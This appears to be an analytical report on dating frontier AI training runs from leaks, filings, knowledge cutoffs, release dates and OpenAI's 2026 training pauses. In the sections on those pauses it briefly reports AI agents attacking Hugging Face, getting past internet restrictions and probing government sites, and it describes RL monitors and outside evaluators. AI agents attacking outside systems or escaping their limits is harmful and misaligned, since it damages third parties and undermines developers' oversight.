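The Verge's source was less accurate about the release. The report said OpenAI planned to release the model by December, but Boet's *OpenAI Says It Won't Release a Model Called Orion This Year* reports that a spokesperson told TechCrunch the company had no plans to release "a model code-named Orion" in 2024. This statement left room for a release under another name and did not dispute that training was over. According to *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, OpenAI by then expected to introduce the model in early 2025. The finished Orion had reportedly improved on GPT-4 by much less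 than GPT-4 had on GPT-3.

The release came about five months after the party. An analyst who knew only the release date and counted back 90 days would have put the start of training in late November 2024, two months after the researchers celebrated its end.

### What other leaks add

Some runs never lead to a release, and leaks may be the only public evidence of them. Anthropic had promised a model called Claude 3.5 Opus for late 2024, then removed the promise from its website. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* quotes a December 2024 report by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, that Anthropic had finished training the model and was using it internally to generate training data for a smaller one. Bloomberg's sources had described a slipping timetable. The leaked accounts differed on how good the model was, but they all indicated that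 Anthropic had put a lot of computing power into it. If SemiAnalysis was right, the run had ended by the time of its report, and anyone who dated Anthropic's training from its releases would have missed it.

A leak about a model's quality can also help date its training. Google employees told reporters in late 2024 that the next Gemini was improving more slowly than they had expected, despite more data and computing power. They could only know that if there were weights to test, so training had begun by then. It may not have ended, because engineers can test a checkpoint mid-run. Google reportedly planned to introduce the model in December, but that month it made only the smallest member of the new family, Gemini 2.0 Flash, available to the public.

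The most useful leaks give the length of the run, so the analyst doesn't need its start and end dates. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites SemiAnalysis's reading of leaked data, which put GPT-4's training at 90 to 100 days on about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. An A100 peaks at 312 trillion FLOP per second, so 25,000 of them running at full speed for 95 days would perform 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch's figure for GPT-4 is 2.1 × 10²⁵, which implies utilisation of about 33%, a normal level for a large run.

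Epoch's figure of 95 days probably doesn't confirm the leak, because it is the midpoint of the leaked range and the second-hand reports behind it may well include the same leak. The same caution applies to press coverage of a leak. Ten articles about the end of Orion's training may all be based on what one person told The Verge.

### Grok 5 and Grok 4.8

Elon Musk talks about his company's training more than other AI executives do, so xAI's models are a good test of how useful such statements are. On 17 September 2025 he wrote that "Grok 5 starts training in a few weeks" (quoted in LatestLY's *Grok 5 Training To Begin Soon*, 2025). In October, TeslaMagz, a site that follows Musk's companies, reported that he had confirmed a September start and that the release would come before the end of the year. A few weeks after 17 September is October at the earliest, so the site had probably reported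 a planned start as one that had already happened.

In November 2025 Musk moved the release to the first quarter of 2026. In June 2026 Omni's Swedish-language article *Glömda frågan vid hajpen* reported that the model had been delayed several times and that nobody outside the company knew when to expect it.

On 20 May, SpaceX, which had acquired xAI in February 2026, filed a prospectus for its stock market listing. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, quotes a passage in which SpaceX described Grok 5 as "currently being trained at COLOSSUS II", one of its data centres near Memphis. The run had therefore started but not finished by 20 May.

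Musk's post and the prospectus show only that training started sometime in the 245 days between 17 September and 20 May. If the September report was right, the run had lasted at least 232 days by 20 May, which matches the roughly 230 days that Epoch's trend predicts for a late-2026 frontier model. An analyst could easily mistake this match for support for both the report and the trend. If training instead began on 1 April 2026, it had been going for only 49 days, and an estimate of 232 days would be nearly five times too high.

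SpaceX named the site in its prospectus, so an analyst can look up when the halls at Colossus II opened and use that as the earliest start for any training done there. The electricity record would be harder to interpret, because SpaceX disclosed in the same passage that Anthropic had begun renting capacity across Colossus and Colossus II in May. Part of the site's load from that month may be Anthropic's.

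Musk's post of 10 November 2026 about a different model, Grok 4.8, is precise about phases. He wrote that pretraining was complete, that the fine-tuning data had needed a lot of cleaning, and that the model was now in RL, with its test scores starting to climb. So by 10 November pretraining had ended and RL was under way. EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026) reports this correctly. The French site Tesla Mag's *Grok 4.8 arrive cette semaine, annonce Elon Musk* (2026) opens by announcing that the model's training is finished and only further down explains that this means pretraining. Anyone who read only the first paragraph would have thought the run was over while RL was still going on.

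Even this post doesn't establish exactly when pretraining ended. Musk blamed the delay partly on a complete rewrite of xAI's software for RL and inference, and the data cleaning also took time. If either held up the start of RL, pretraining may have ended weeks before he mentioned it, and xAI may have used the chips for something else during those weeks.

A statement about the phase of training can be more informative than a date. *GPT 6*, a running list of statements and leaks about OpenAI's models, quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, describing GPT-5.5 in April 2026 as "a new pre-train". Readers can take this to mean that its training did not simply continue from an earlier model's weights.

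### Prospectuses

A prospectus deserves more trust than a post on X because investors can sue the company if it is misleading. SpaceX warns in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 1 June, that the contents are accurate only as of that date. Companies often draft these filings and submit them confidentially months before publication, as Anthropic did in June 2026 for a filing it published in October, so an analyst should read a word like "currently" as referring to the date on the cover.

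Statements written with legal care can still be imprecise. SpaceX wrote in the June amendment that "ongoing training" of its next models "is expected to scale toward multiple trillions of parameters". This combines training already under way with a planned increase in scale. An analyst can conclude that training of at least one new model had begun by 1 June, but not which model it was or whether the run with trillions of parameters had started.

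Anthropic's prospectus is more useful for estimating spending than for dating training runs. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* gives almost $9 billion of compute and infrastructure costs for the six months to 30 June 2026, up from $2.3 billion a year before. Six months is long enough for two 90-day runs. Revenue rose from $1.2 billion to $16.3 billion over the same interval, so much of the extra computing may have gone to serving customers.

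Two passages from the filing concern timing, but neither gives dates for a training run. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* quotes the company as needing a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of model releases to stay competitive. If releases overlap, the training runs behind them probably do too, so a report that Anthropic "is training a new model" would be true at almost any time.

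The other passage concerns the call by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for AI companies to pace the frontier. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, on his blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from a close reading that the company does not intend to slow down alone. A later post on the blog quotes the prospectus as saying that the call "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". An analyst who read Amodei's essay in September and predicted a pause at Anthropic would have had no basis for doing so.

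### Notices to regulators

A notice under the EU's AI Act can date the start of a run fairly precisely if the provider reports, within the two weeks allowed, that the run has already passed 10²⁵ FLOP. That means the run crossed the threshold in the previous 14 days. The hypothetical cluster of 30,000 H100s needs about ten days to reach it, so its run would have started 10 to 24 days before the notice.

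But a provider that follows the Commission's guidance will send the notice before pretraining starts, so the notice has the same weaknesses as a statement that a company "will begin training". The official who receives it would need to ask whether pretraining had started when the provider sent it.

In the United States, a planned federal framework for submitting models to the government before release could help date the end of a training run. *GPT 6* reproduces a press report in which an unnamed source said that OpenAI's next models, then already in testing, would be the first to go through the framework. The submitted version would have finished training by the submission date, but the same weights could still undergo further RL before release.

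### Reasons to exaggerate, understate or stay silent

Developers that are raising money or recruiting have reason to sound further along than they are. Omni quotes Musk telling an investor conference that Grok 5 would be the smartest AI in the world by a significant margin, when its release was already late. If a developer exaggerates by saying that a run has begun or finished before it has, the true date may fall after the one the analyst recorded as the latest possible.

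A developer may instead want to seem less advanced, to keep rivals guessing or to avoid attention from regulators. Since the Commission leaves small experimental runs out of cumulative compute, a provider also has some incentive to describe the early weeks of a large run as an experiment. Understatement would make the run appear to start later and be shorter. Admissions against the speaker's interest are easier to believe, such as Musk's account of Grok 4.8's delay and OpenAI's announcements in 2026 that it had paused some of its training.

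Most developers say nothing. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes pretraining measurements as closely guarded trade secrets. OpenAI broke with this practice on 22 November 2026, when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. The loss measures how badly a model predicts held-out text. Pachocki acknowledges in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position, but he gives no dates for the runs.

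The figures still limit when pretraining could have begun or ended. According to thezvi, OpenAI's graph runs beyond GPT-6.2 to a further internal model. A model's loss cannot be measured until it has trained weights, so that model's pretraining had begun by 22 November. Microsoft responded by publishing a score for a model it calls MAI-2 Base. If the name is accurate, MAI-2 had finished pretraining by the day of the response, although Microsoft was discussing safety standards, not its schedule.

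Anthropic also has a legal reason for silence. Its post-listing quiet period lasts until 14 December 2026, and Mowshowitz points out that if it published a new technical figure, investors might ask why the figure was missing from the prospectus. The absence of training news from Anthropic that autumn is therefore weak evidence about its training runs.

### Hiring

Job adverts, staff moves and public profiles are free to collect and come from people close to the work, but they are much worse than company statements for dating a training run.

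A developer that advertises for engineers to run pretraining on a new cluster presumably plans a large run. But the analyst has to guess how long hiring will take and how soon the work will follow, and a growing company may advertise for the same skills all year. This uncertainty is large compared with the length of some documented runs. Arcee's pretraining took 33 days, so an advert posted on the first day could easily have still been open on the last. Marin's took about 77 days, so misjudging the delay between advert and launch by two months would have put the estimated start date off by most of the length of the run.

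A researcher's professional profile might list the first and last months of their work on a model's pretraining, but that period includes preparation before the run and analysis after it. People also tend to name a project only once the company has released the model. If several colleagues list the same first month, that would be reasonable evidence of when the project started, but the first weight update could have come weeks or months later.

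If several pretraining specialists leave a company or move to its RL team, that might mean a run has ended, but departures might equally mean that a rival offered more money. Former employees speak more freely, but often about strategy. For example, according to Transformer, former OpenAI chief research officer Bob McGrew has publicly insisted that pretraining isn't dead, which doesn't help date any run.

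Hiring indicates a plan, perhaps months ahead of the run, but does not establish when the run starts or ends. It may be more useful for finding where the run takes place. An advert for technicians that names a town, a type of chip and an opening date can lead an analyst to the right data hall, where images and electricity records are better evidence of when the work began.

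## Release dates and knowledge cutoffs

Most runs produce no leaks, but developers publish a release date and a knowledge cutoff for almost every commercial model. The knowledge cutoff is the date after which the model's training data holds little or nothing. These dates bound the end of training, because training that used data up to the cutoff can't have ended before it, and the released version must have finished training by its release date.

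### What the two dates enclose

GPT-5.5 came out on 23 April 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5*, a reference page for software developers, gives its knowledge cutoff as 1 December 2025. Its training therefore ended sometime in the 143 days between those dates. The date in the page's version label, "gpt-5.5-2026-04-23", is the release date, not the date of the weights.

The start date is much less certain than the end date. If pretraining lasted between 30 and 180 days, as documented runs suggest, a run that ended on 1 December began no earlier than 4 June 2025, and one that ended on release day began no later than 24 March 2026. The window for the start is therefore 293 days, about twice as wide as the window for the end.

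An analyst can narrow this by assuming that the developer finished collecting data before pretraining began, since the text needs filtering and deduplication first. The run would then have started after the cutoff. GPT-4 fits this assumption. Its data mostly stopped in September 2021, and the model finished training in August 2022, according to its system card (the safety report OpenAI published with it). If Epoch's figure of 95 days is right, pretraining began in late April or May 2022, seven or eight months after the cutoff.

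Recent models leave much less time for training between cutoff and release. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a newsletter article, gives Claude Opus 5 a cutoff of May 2026, and the model was out by 24 July. A 90-day pretraining run that began on 1 May would have ended on 30 July, after the release, and post-training would have taken more time. So either Anthropic pretrained Opus 5 in well under 90 days, or training began before the last of the data arrived.

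### New data on an old base model

A model's knowledge cutoff is a poor guide to when it was pretrained if the developer added recent data long afterward. Suppose a developer pretrains a base model from January to April 2025 on data up to November 2024. In January 2026 it trains the same weights for a few more weeks on newer text, then does RL, and in April 2026 it releases the result with a January 2026 cutoff. The cutoff and release date correctly place the end of training between January and April 2026. But an analyst who assumes the long pretraining run ended then will date its end at least eight months too late and search the wrong months of the site's electricity record.

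In Big Technology Podcast's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman on GPT-5.5 “Spud,” AI Model Moats* (2026), Greg Brockman lists "mid-training" as a stage of development between pretraining and RL. The term usually refers to further training on selected or newer data. A single published cutoff doesn't show whether developers added the latest data during pretraining or mid-training.

Anthropic publishes two cutoffs for some models, which helps a little. The training data cutoff is the end of the date range of all the data used, and the reliable knowledge cutoff is the date through which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on public information through July 2025, but its knowledge is most reliable only through January 2025. Anthropic's *Models overview* shows a five-month gap for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. For Claude Opus 4.7, both dates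 are January 2026.

A difference of several months between the reliable cutoff and the training data cutoff could mean that pretraining used older data and a smaller amount of newer data was added later, as in the eight-month error above. It could also arise because people go on writing about an event for months, so the last few months before any collection date are thinly covered even if all the data goes into one run. Anthropic's definitions fit both explanations. The training data cutoff is the better lower limit for the end of all training, while the reliable cutoff is the more cautious one for the end of pretraining.

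The choice of cutoff can matter a good deal. Sonnet 4.5 came out on 29 September 2025, 90 days after the start of July but 271 days after the start of January. A developer's pages can also give different dates. *Models overview* gives January 2026 as the end of Sonnet 4.6's training data, while Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives August 2025, which the first page lists as the reliable cutoff. Sonnet 4.6 came out in mid-February 2026, so the window in which its training ended is about seven weeks long by the first page's date and more than six months long by the second's.

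Developers can also keep collecting training data during post-training, after the web text ends. Anthropic lists feedback, bug reports and synthetic data from other models among the data it may have used to train Claude Sonnet 5.5. A cutoff that describes knowledge of world events does not necessarily cover such data.

### Nine models

The table gives cutoff and release dates for nine models. Where the developer names only a month for the cutoff, the last column counts from the first day of that month, which gives the longest possible interval. The GPT-4o cutoff comes from *LLM knowledge cutoff dates*, a secondary list, and the others come from the developers.

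| Model | Cutoff | Reported end of pretraining | Release | Days from cutoff to release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | September 2021 | August 2022 | 14 March 2023 | 559 |
| GPT-4o | 1 October 2023 | None | 13 May 2024 | 225 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | July 2025 | None | 29 September 2025 | 90 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | August 2025 | None | 24 November 2025 | 115 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | August 2025 | None | 5 February 2026 | 188 |
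| Claude Opus 4.7 | January 2026 | None | 16 April 2026 | 105 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 December 2025 | By 24 March 2026 | 23 April 2026 | 143 |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | None | 9 June 2026 | 159 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | None | 3 September 2026 | 126 |

For the seven models released since September 2025, the interval between knowledge cutoff and release runs from three to just over six months, compared with a year and a half for GPT-4. These two easily found dates now give a fairly good estimate of when training ended. The estimate doesn't require knowing when pretraining ended, which is unknown for most of these models.

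Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 share a cutoff, and so do Opus 4.7 and Fable 5. Models with the same cutoff may share a base model, but the date alone doesn't establish that. Fable 5 belongs to a class above Opus, so it probably has its own weights. Anthropic now lists June 2026, apparently as the knowledge cutoff, for Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. The simplest explanation is that the company prepares one collection of data and trains models of several sizes on it. The cutoff would then be the date of the collection, and the training runs could have started weeks apart.

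Many releases don't involve new pretraining. In *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* (SemiAnalysis), Kan, Nanos and Kruse (2026) count at least one new coding checkpoint from a major developer in every week of the preceding three months, and treat new pretraining runs as much rarer. For an ordinary update, the most recent RL must have ended by the release date, but the pretraining may be a year old.

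### GPT-5.5 and the Spud report

GPT-5.5 is the best-documented recent case of the interval between pretraining and release, and outsiders got it wrong in two different ways.

On 24 March 2026, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman told staff that the company had finished the initial development of its next major model, code-named Spud, according to The Information's *OpenAI CEO Shifts Responsibilities, Preps ‘Spud’ AI Model*. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally*, which summarizes that report, describes the milestone as the end of pretraining. It adds that Altman expected to have a very strong model in "a few weeks" and that OpenAI would close its video app, Sora, partly to free computing capacity for Spud.

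The 24th is only the date of Altman's message and of the press report about it. Pretraining could have ended days or weeks earlier, but secondary sites soon reported the 24th as the date it ended. Law (2026), in *OpenAI Raises $122 Billion, Kills Sora and Reveals a Model Called Spud*, an article for corporate technology buyers, put the end of pretraining on 24 March and credited the date to The Information. Enterprise DNA (2026) gave the same date and wrote that Altman had confirmed the milestone that day. AgentWiki's *GPT-5.5 'Spud'* also gave that date and placed the pretraining at the Abilene campus. All three probably depend on the same report.

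Before the release, Brockman told Kantrowitz in an interview, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that Spud was a new base model containing about two years of research. He said RL would come next, followed by a final stage of post-training to improve the model's behaviour and usability. To an outsider, this sounded like several more months of work.

GPT-5.5 came out 30 days after the report. An outside analyst who follows the developers' hardware closely judged the model unlikely to be Spud, because OpenAI would have had to rush post-training and safety testing to an unprecedented degree. The price also suggested that it was not Spud. OpenAI charged $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, about the same as Anthropic charged for Opus 4.7, while the analyst had expected Spud to compete with Anthropic's much larger Claude Mythos Preview, which cost $25 and $125. The analyst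 allowed that GPT-5.5 might be Spud and the reporting misleading, either because pretraining had ended well before 24 March or because the recent milestone was something else.

On the day GPT-5.5 was released, the host of Big Technology Podcast asked Brockman to confirm that it was Spud, and he answered "Yes." Kan and colleagues also describe it as the first public release based on Spud.

The analyst mistakenly trusted the reported timing more than the identity of the model. When the gap between the end of pretraining and release looks impossibly short, one of the two dates may be wrong. Here the release date was certain, but the date for the end of pretraining was only the latest possible one.

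Some evidence suggests that pretraining ended before 24 March. By 24 April, Kan and colleagues had been testing GPT-5.5 for "the past few weeks". Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* reports that some Nvidia employees had tested it for several weeks, and Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates*, reports similar early access at the Bank of New York. If "several weeks" means three, testers had a usable version by 2 April, nine days after Altman's message. Nine days is very little time for RL, fine-tuning and enough safety work to let a bank try the model, so post-training had probably started before 24 March.

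Altman's remark at an event on 11 March is less direct evidence of the same thing. He said OpenAI was training, at Abilene, what he hoped would be the best model in the world. OpenAI and Nvidia claimed that GPT-5.5 was trained on a cluster of 100,000 GB200 chips, but according to Kan and colleagues, "trained" meant only RL, and the training never reached that scale. If that cluster is the one at Abilene and Altman was referring to Spud, pretraining had finished by 11 March, at least 43 days before the release. Both conditions are plausible but unconfirmed.

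It would also mean that AgentWiki linked the site to the wrong training phase. Anyone using Abilene's electricity use to time Spud's pretraining would have been timing its RL instead.

An analyst who believes that pretraining ended on 24 March and lasted 90 days will put the start on 24 December. If it really ended on 1 March, the same 90 days began on 1 December, the day of the knowledge cutoff. If all the data was ready before the run began, pretraining took place between 1 December and 24 March and lasted at most 113 days. If OpenAI added the newest data at mid-training, that limit doesn't apply, and the run could have started in the summer of 2025.

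### The gap from pretraining to release

If GPT-5.5's pretraining used data up to the knowledge cutoff, pretraining ended between 30 and 143 days before release. The gap was longer for OpenAI's earlier models. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022 and came out 195 to 225 days later, depending on the day in August. The leak about Orion's happy hour in September 2024 suggests that OpenAI released the model, as GPT-4.5, about five months after training ended.

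The gap has probably shortened, but the evidence is only three models from one company, and the figure for the middle one depends on an anonymous source. For other developers, we have only the interval from cutoff to release, which is an upper limit on the gap if pretraining used the latest data. On that assumption, the gap for each of the recent Anthropic models in the table is at most 188 days, shorter than GPT-4's.

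Some of the time goes to post-training, which has grown since GPT-4. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5.5 had "substantial post-training" after pretraining, then safety assessments to decide which protections to release it with. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) describes internal and external red-teamers (testers who try to make a model misbehave), extra tests of the model's cybersecurity and biology abilities, and feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners.

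The gaps have shrunk while the list of tasks has grown, partly because developers don't start each task from nothing. Outside experts had been helping OpenAI develop and test its cyber safeguards for months before GPT-5.5 came out, and the company had introduced an earlier version of them with GPT-5.2. Anthropic released Sonnet 5.5 with the protections against chemical and biological misuse that it had already built for Opus 5. Competition is another reason. Goldman notes that GPT-5.5 followed GPT-5.4 by only six weeks, and treats this as a sign of how hard the companies are competing for business customers.

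The six weeks between the releases are not a measure of how long either model took to train. If Spud's pretraining lasted at least 30 days and ended by 24 March, it began by 22 February, before GPT-5.4 was on sale. Using the time between two releases as an estimate of how long the second model took to make gives too short a figure whenever work on the two overlaps.

Deliberate delay, by contrast, can make a gap longer than the work requires. On 7 August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reported that OpenAI couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which it had tested internally, and would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI also told the US government that it planned to delay the release. Astra came out on 3 September.

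OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a two-week pause earlier in the summer in certain frontier training, including some for Astra, after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Smaller-scale work then continued under stricter controls. OpenAI held back larger RL runs intended for future versions of Astra for longer, and restarted the main one on 28 August, six days before the release. Electricity records from those weeks could therefore show training restarting after the released model was finished.

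A gap taken from one model is a poor correction for another, even at the same company and in the same year. GPT-5.5's apparent gap of 30 days, counted back from 3 September, would put the end of Astra's pretraining at 4 August, three days before Axios reported the results of OpenAI's internal tests. Pretraining had almost certainly ended well before then, because a company doesn't normally discover critical capabilities in a model three days after its base is ready.

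### Testers, internal use and staged releases

Outsiders can often show that a model existed before its release date, because some people use it before the public does. Testers had GPT-5.5 for weeks before its release, and OpenAI says an internal version helped find a new proof about Ramsey numbers, a topic in combinatorics. OpenAI also used the model to improve the software that would serve it to customers. The announcement doesn't date this work, but a dated proof or tester's post would show that the model had trained weights by then.

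Such a date gives a tighter bound on the end of pretraining than on the end of post-training, because the developer can continue RL while the testers work. Kan and colleagues' weeks of testing therefore show that Spud's pretraining had finished, but the weights they used may have differed from those OpenAI put on sale on 23 April.

Developers' safety reports sometimes contain better dates. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview dates the decision to deploy the model inside the company to 24 February 2026, before the public announcement. An analyst relying on the announcement would have set the latest possible end of pretraining at least two weeks too late.

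Mythos Preview had no ordinary release date because Anthropic offered it by invitation only, for defensive cybersecurity work. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* describes a less restricted release, in which a limited group of organisations got the model first and paying ChatGPT users got it within days. GPT-5.5 reached ChatGPT subscribers on 23 April and the API, the interface that other companies' software uses, a day later. When sources give different release dates for one model, the earliest is the tightest upper limit on when training ended, as long as every group received the same weights.

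## Pauses, restarts and chains of runs

Release dates, cutoffs and company statements limit when a run could have started and ended. The compute formula also requires the active time between those limits, which depends on how often the chips stopped, whether engineers repeated or discarded any work, and whether the weights came from an earlier run.

### A run with a complete log

Gensyn, a company that works on verifiable training, describes one small run in unusual detail in *Open-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026). The run trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens, using 48 H100s. It lasted 29.5 calendar days, and the chips were training for 27.8 of them. Failures and other engineering problems took up the other 1.7 days. An outsider who knew only the first and last dates would have overestimated the active time by 6%.

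The run had seven segments. After each stop, the engineers restarted from the latest checkpoint and repeated the steps the chips had done since. Gensyn's software makes every operation give exactly the same result on any supported hardware, and after each step it computes a hash, a short code that changes if any of the weights change. The repeated steps produced the same hashes as before. This showed that each new segment continued the previous one, which a power meter can't show.

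Gensyn released a checkpoint for every 100 steps. If the engineers restarted from these checkpoints, the six restarts repeated at most 600 of the run's 80,957 steps, or less than 1%.

Keeping this kind of record makes training much slower. On the same 48 chips, ordinary training software processed about 1.1 million tokens a second, while Gensyn's processed about 170,000 with hashing switched on. At the faster rate, training would have taken four days instead of four weeks. The chips ran at only about 5% of their peak arithmetic rate, so an analyst who knew the chips and the active days but assumed the usual 40% would have overestimated the compute eightfold. An estimate from energy would also have been far too high, because the chips still drew about half their rated power. If a treaty required training that inspectors could replay exactly, runs would for now take several times longer.

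### Work repeated and work thrown away

Larger runs fail more often, so their engineers repeat more. If failures come at random, each one destroys on average half of the work done between two checkpoints, and

share of work repeated ≈ c ÷ (2M)

where c is the time between checkpoints and M is the average time between failures. The 504-chip run in *From Detection to Recovery* saved a checkpoint about every two and a half hours, and its software went through 12 chains of automatic restarts in 55 days. If each one cost an hour and a quarter of training, the chips repeated 15 hours of work, about 1% of the total.

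Meta's Llama 3 405B training run failed about every three hours. If it had saved checkpoints as rarely as the 504-chip run, it would have repeated at least 40% of its work. Meta would have needed a checkpoint roughly every 18 minutes to keep that share under 5%.

Two standard estimates of compute disagree when a developer repeats part of a run. Suppose that on day 50 of the invented pretraining run, the engineers find that the model has stopped improving and go back to the checkpoint from day 40. The chips still train for 80 days in all, but only 70 of those days contribute to the final weights. The chip-time formula gives 8.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is the compute the developer used. The token method counts each token once and gives 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is what the developer would have used had nothing gone wrong.

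Engineers sometimes abandon a whole attempt. Gensyn's first run went wrong gradually, and the trouble became visible after about 25,000 steps. The team traced it to a software fault, fixed it, changed the model's design slightly and apparently began again. At the speed of the released run, 25,000 steps take eight days, and the official figure of 29.5 days seems to cover only the released run. Anyone watching the cluster would probably have seen at least a week more training than that.

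For the invented frontier model, an abandoned 20-day attempt on the same 30,000 chips would add 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and bring the pretraining total to about 1.0 × 10²⁶. The European Commission excludes failed experiments from cumulative compute, but power data include the electricity they used. An analyst who works from power data will therefore tend to overestimate the model's compute, and usually won't know by how much unless the developer discloses the failures, as Arcee did.

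### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

Developers can also stop a run on purpose. OpenAI did so in the summer of 2026 and again in September, and its own posts are the main evidence for the dates.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face |
| Soon afterwards | It halts some frontier-model inference in its research clusters, for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access |
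| Between 20 July and 18 August | It pauses RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment |
| 6 or 7 August | It concludes that it can't rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra |
| 18 August | It announces the two-week pause and says its largest planned RL run is still on hold |
| 28 August | It restarts the large RL run |
| 20 September | It stops a training run after an agent gets past its internet restrictions |
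| By 25 September | It announces a wider halt for its most capable models |

The July date comes from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), and the September dates come from Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

OpenAI disclosed that the summer pause lasted two weeks, but not its dates. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's post of 18 August, describes the pause in the past tense, so it had presumably ended by then and had begun by 4 August. If it was a response to the attack, it began no earlier than 20 July. In that case, the earliest possible pause ran from 20 July to 3 August and the latest from 4 to 18 August. These periods don't overlap, so an analyst can't name any date on which this training was certainly stopped.

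The earlier period is more likely. RL on tool-using tasks requires running inference, so the halt on inference soon after the attack would already have stopped much of that training. OpenAI also wrote in its 1 September post that it had paused for two weeks "after the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident".

The two-week RL pause probably began before OpenAI restricted Astra, and the two partly overlapped. Press coverage could suggest instead that the pause began with the Astra finding. On 7 August Axios described a pause in Astra's development, prompted by the model's cyber capabilities, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that OpenAI's safety framework committed it to pausing development when a model reached the critical level. But OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) places the Astra finding on the evening of 6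 August. A two-week pause starting then would have lasted until 20 August, and OpenAI wrote about the pause as finished on 18 August.

The pause could have substantially reduced Astra's active training time. If its RL ran from 1 July until its release on 3 September, it spanned 64 calendar days. If the pause covered all of this training, at most 50 of those days were active, and using the calendar span would overestimate the compute by 28%. OpenAI wrote only that it had paused "certain training for Astra", so the true error would lie between zero and 28%.

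### The run that was "planned" and "previously paused"

On 18 August, OpenAI called the run it was holding back its "largest planned frontier RL run". On 1 September it wrote that it had restarted "the large frontier RL run that was previously paused". These are almost certainly the same run, but "planned" suggests that training hadn't started, while "paused" suggests that it had.

If OpenAI had only planned the run before the hold, the first weight update came on 28 August, and outsiders know the exact start date of a frontier run, which is very rare. If the run had already begun, 28 August is the date it restarted. It could have started weeks earlier, and its total compute should include the compute used before the hold. The hold lasted at least ten days, from 18 to 28 August, and at most 39 days, if it began on 20 July.

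OpenAI said the larger runs it was holding back were for future versions of Astra. The run that restarted on 28 August was therefore probably a further stage of training on existing weights, so even a firm start date for it would not show when the model's training began.

### The September halt

The wording of the September announcement leaves its scope uncertain. According to Press Trust of India, OpenAI said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. If "with tool-use" applies only to inference, the pause covered all training of those models. If it applies to all three, pretraining could have continued, since a model in pretraining predicts text and doesn't use tools. The Associated Press took the first reading in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026).

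The halt began between 20 September, when OpenAI stopped the affected run, and 25 September, by which time it had announced the wider measure. If a reported end date of 1 October is right, the halt lasted 6 to 11 days. Even if all training stopped, that would change the compute estimate for a 90-day run by at most about an eighth.

### Why the power need not have fallen

Neither pause stopped all of OpenAI's computing. During the summer, the company continued smaller-scale training and evaluations, and moved safety and alignment work to its more secure systems first. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* describes a halt to some high-risk training and testing, while product work, most deployment and most research continued. OpenAI didn't say in August that it had stopped pretraining. It could also have used the paused runs' chips for other jobs.

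OpenAI's new safeguards include automated monitors that check its models' work during RL. OpenAI estimates that they add roughly 20% to the inference compute they monitor. If attempts at tasks take up 80% of an RL run's chip time, monitoring them all would require about 16% more compute. Monitoring doesn't train the model, but an analyst who derives the run's compute from chips and days would count it as training. The same RL on the same chips would also take longer than it did before the attack.

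So a flat load at a site in late July would not be evidence against the pause, and a drop would not be good evidence for it.

### Confirming a pause

There is little public confirmation of the two-week pause from outside OpenAI. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration of the delay to Astra's release, but a company can delay a release without stopping training. Fortune's report of the pause is based on OpenAI's post and its statements to reporters.

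People working inside the company could check much more. Anthropic has committed to hosting embedded third-party evaluators, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026). An evaluator with access to the job scheduler, the software that assigns chips to work, could see when each run started and stopped. For the disputed RL run, the list of saved checkpoints would show whether training had begun before the hold. The evaluator could also find out whether pretraining had continued during a pause and which jobs had used the idle chips.

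Giving outside evaluators access wouldn't necessarily make the dates public. METR, which evaluates AI models, recently studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the published version omits some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions, including an analysis of possible bottlenecks. Developers may also keep the dates of their training runs out of published reports.

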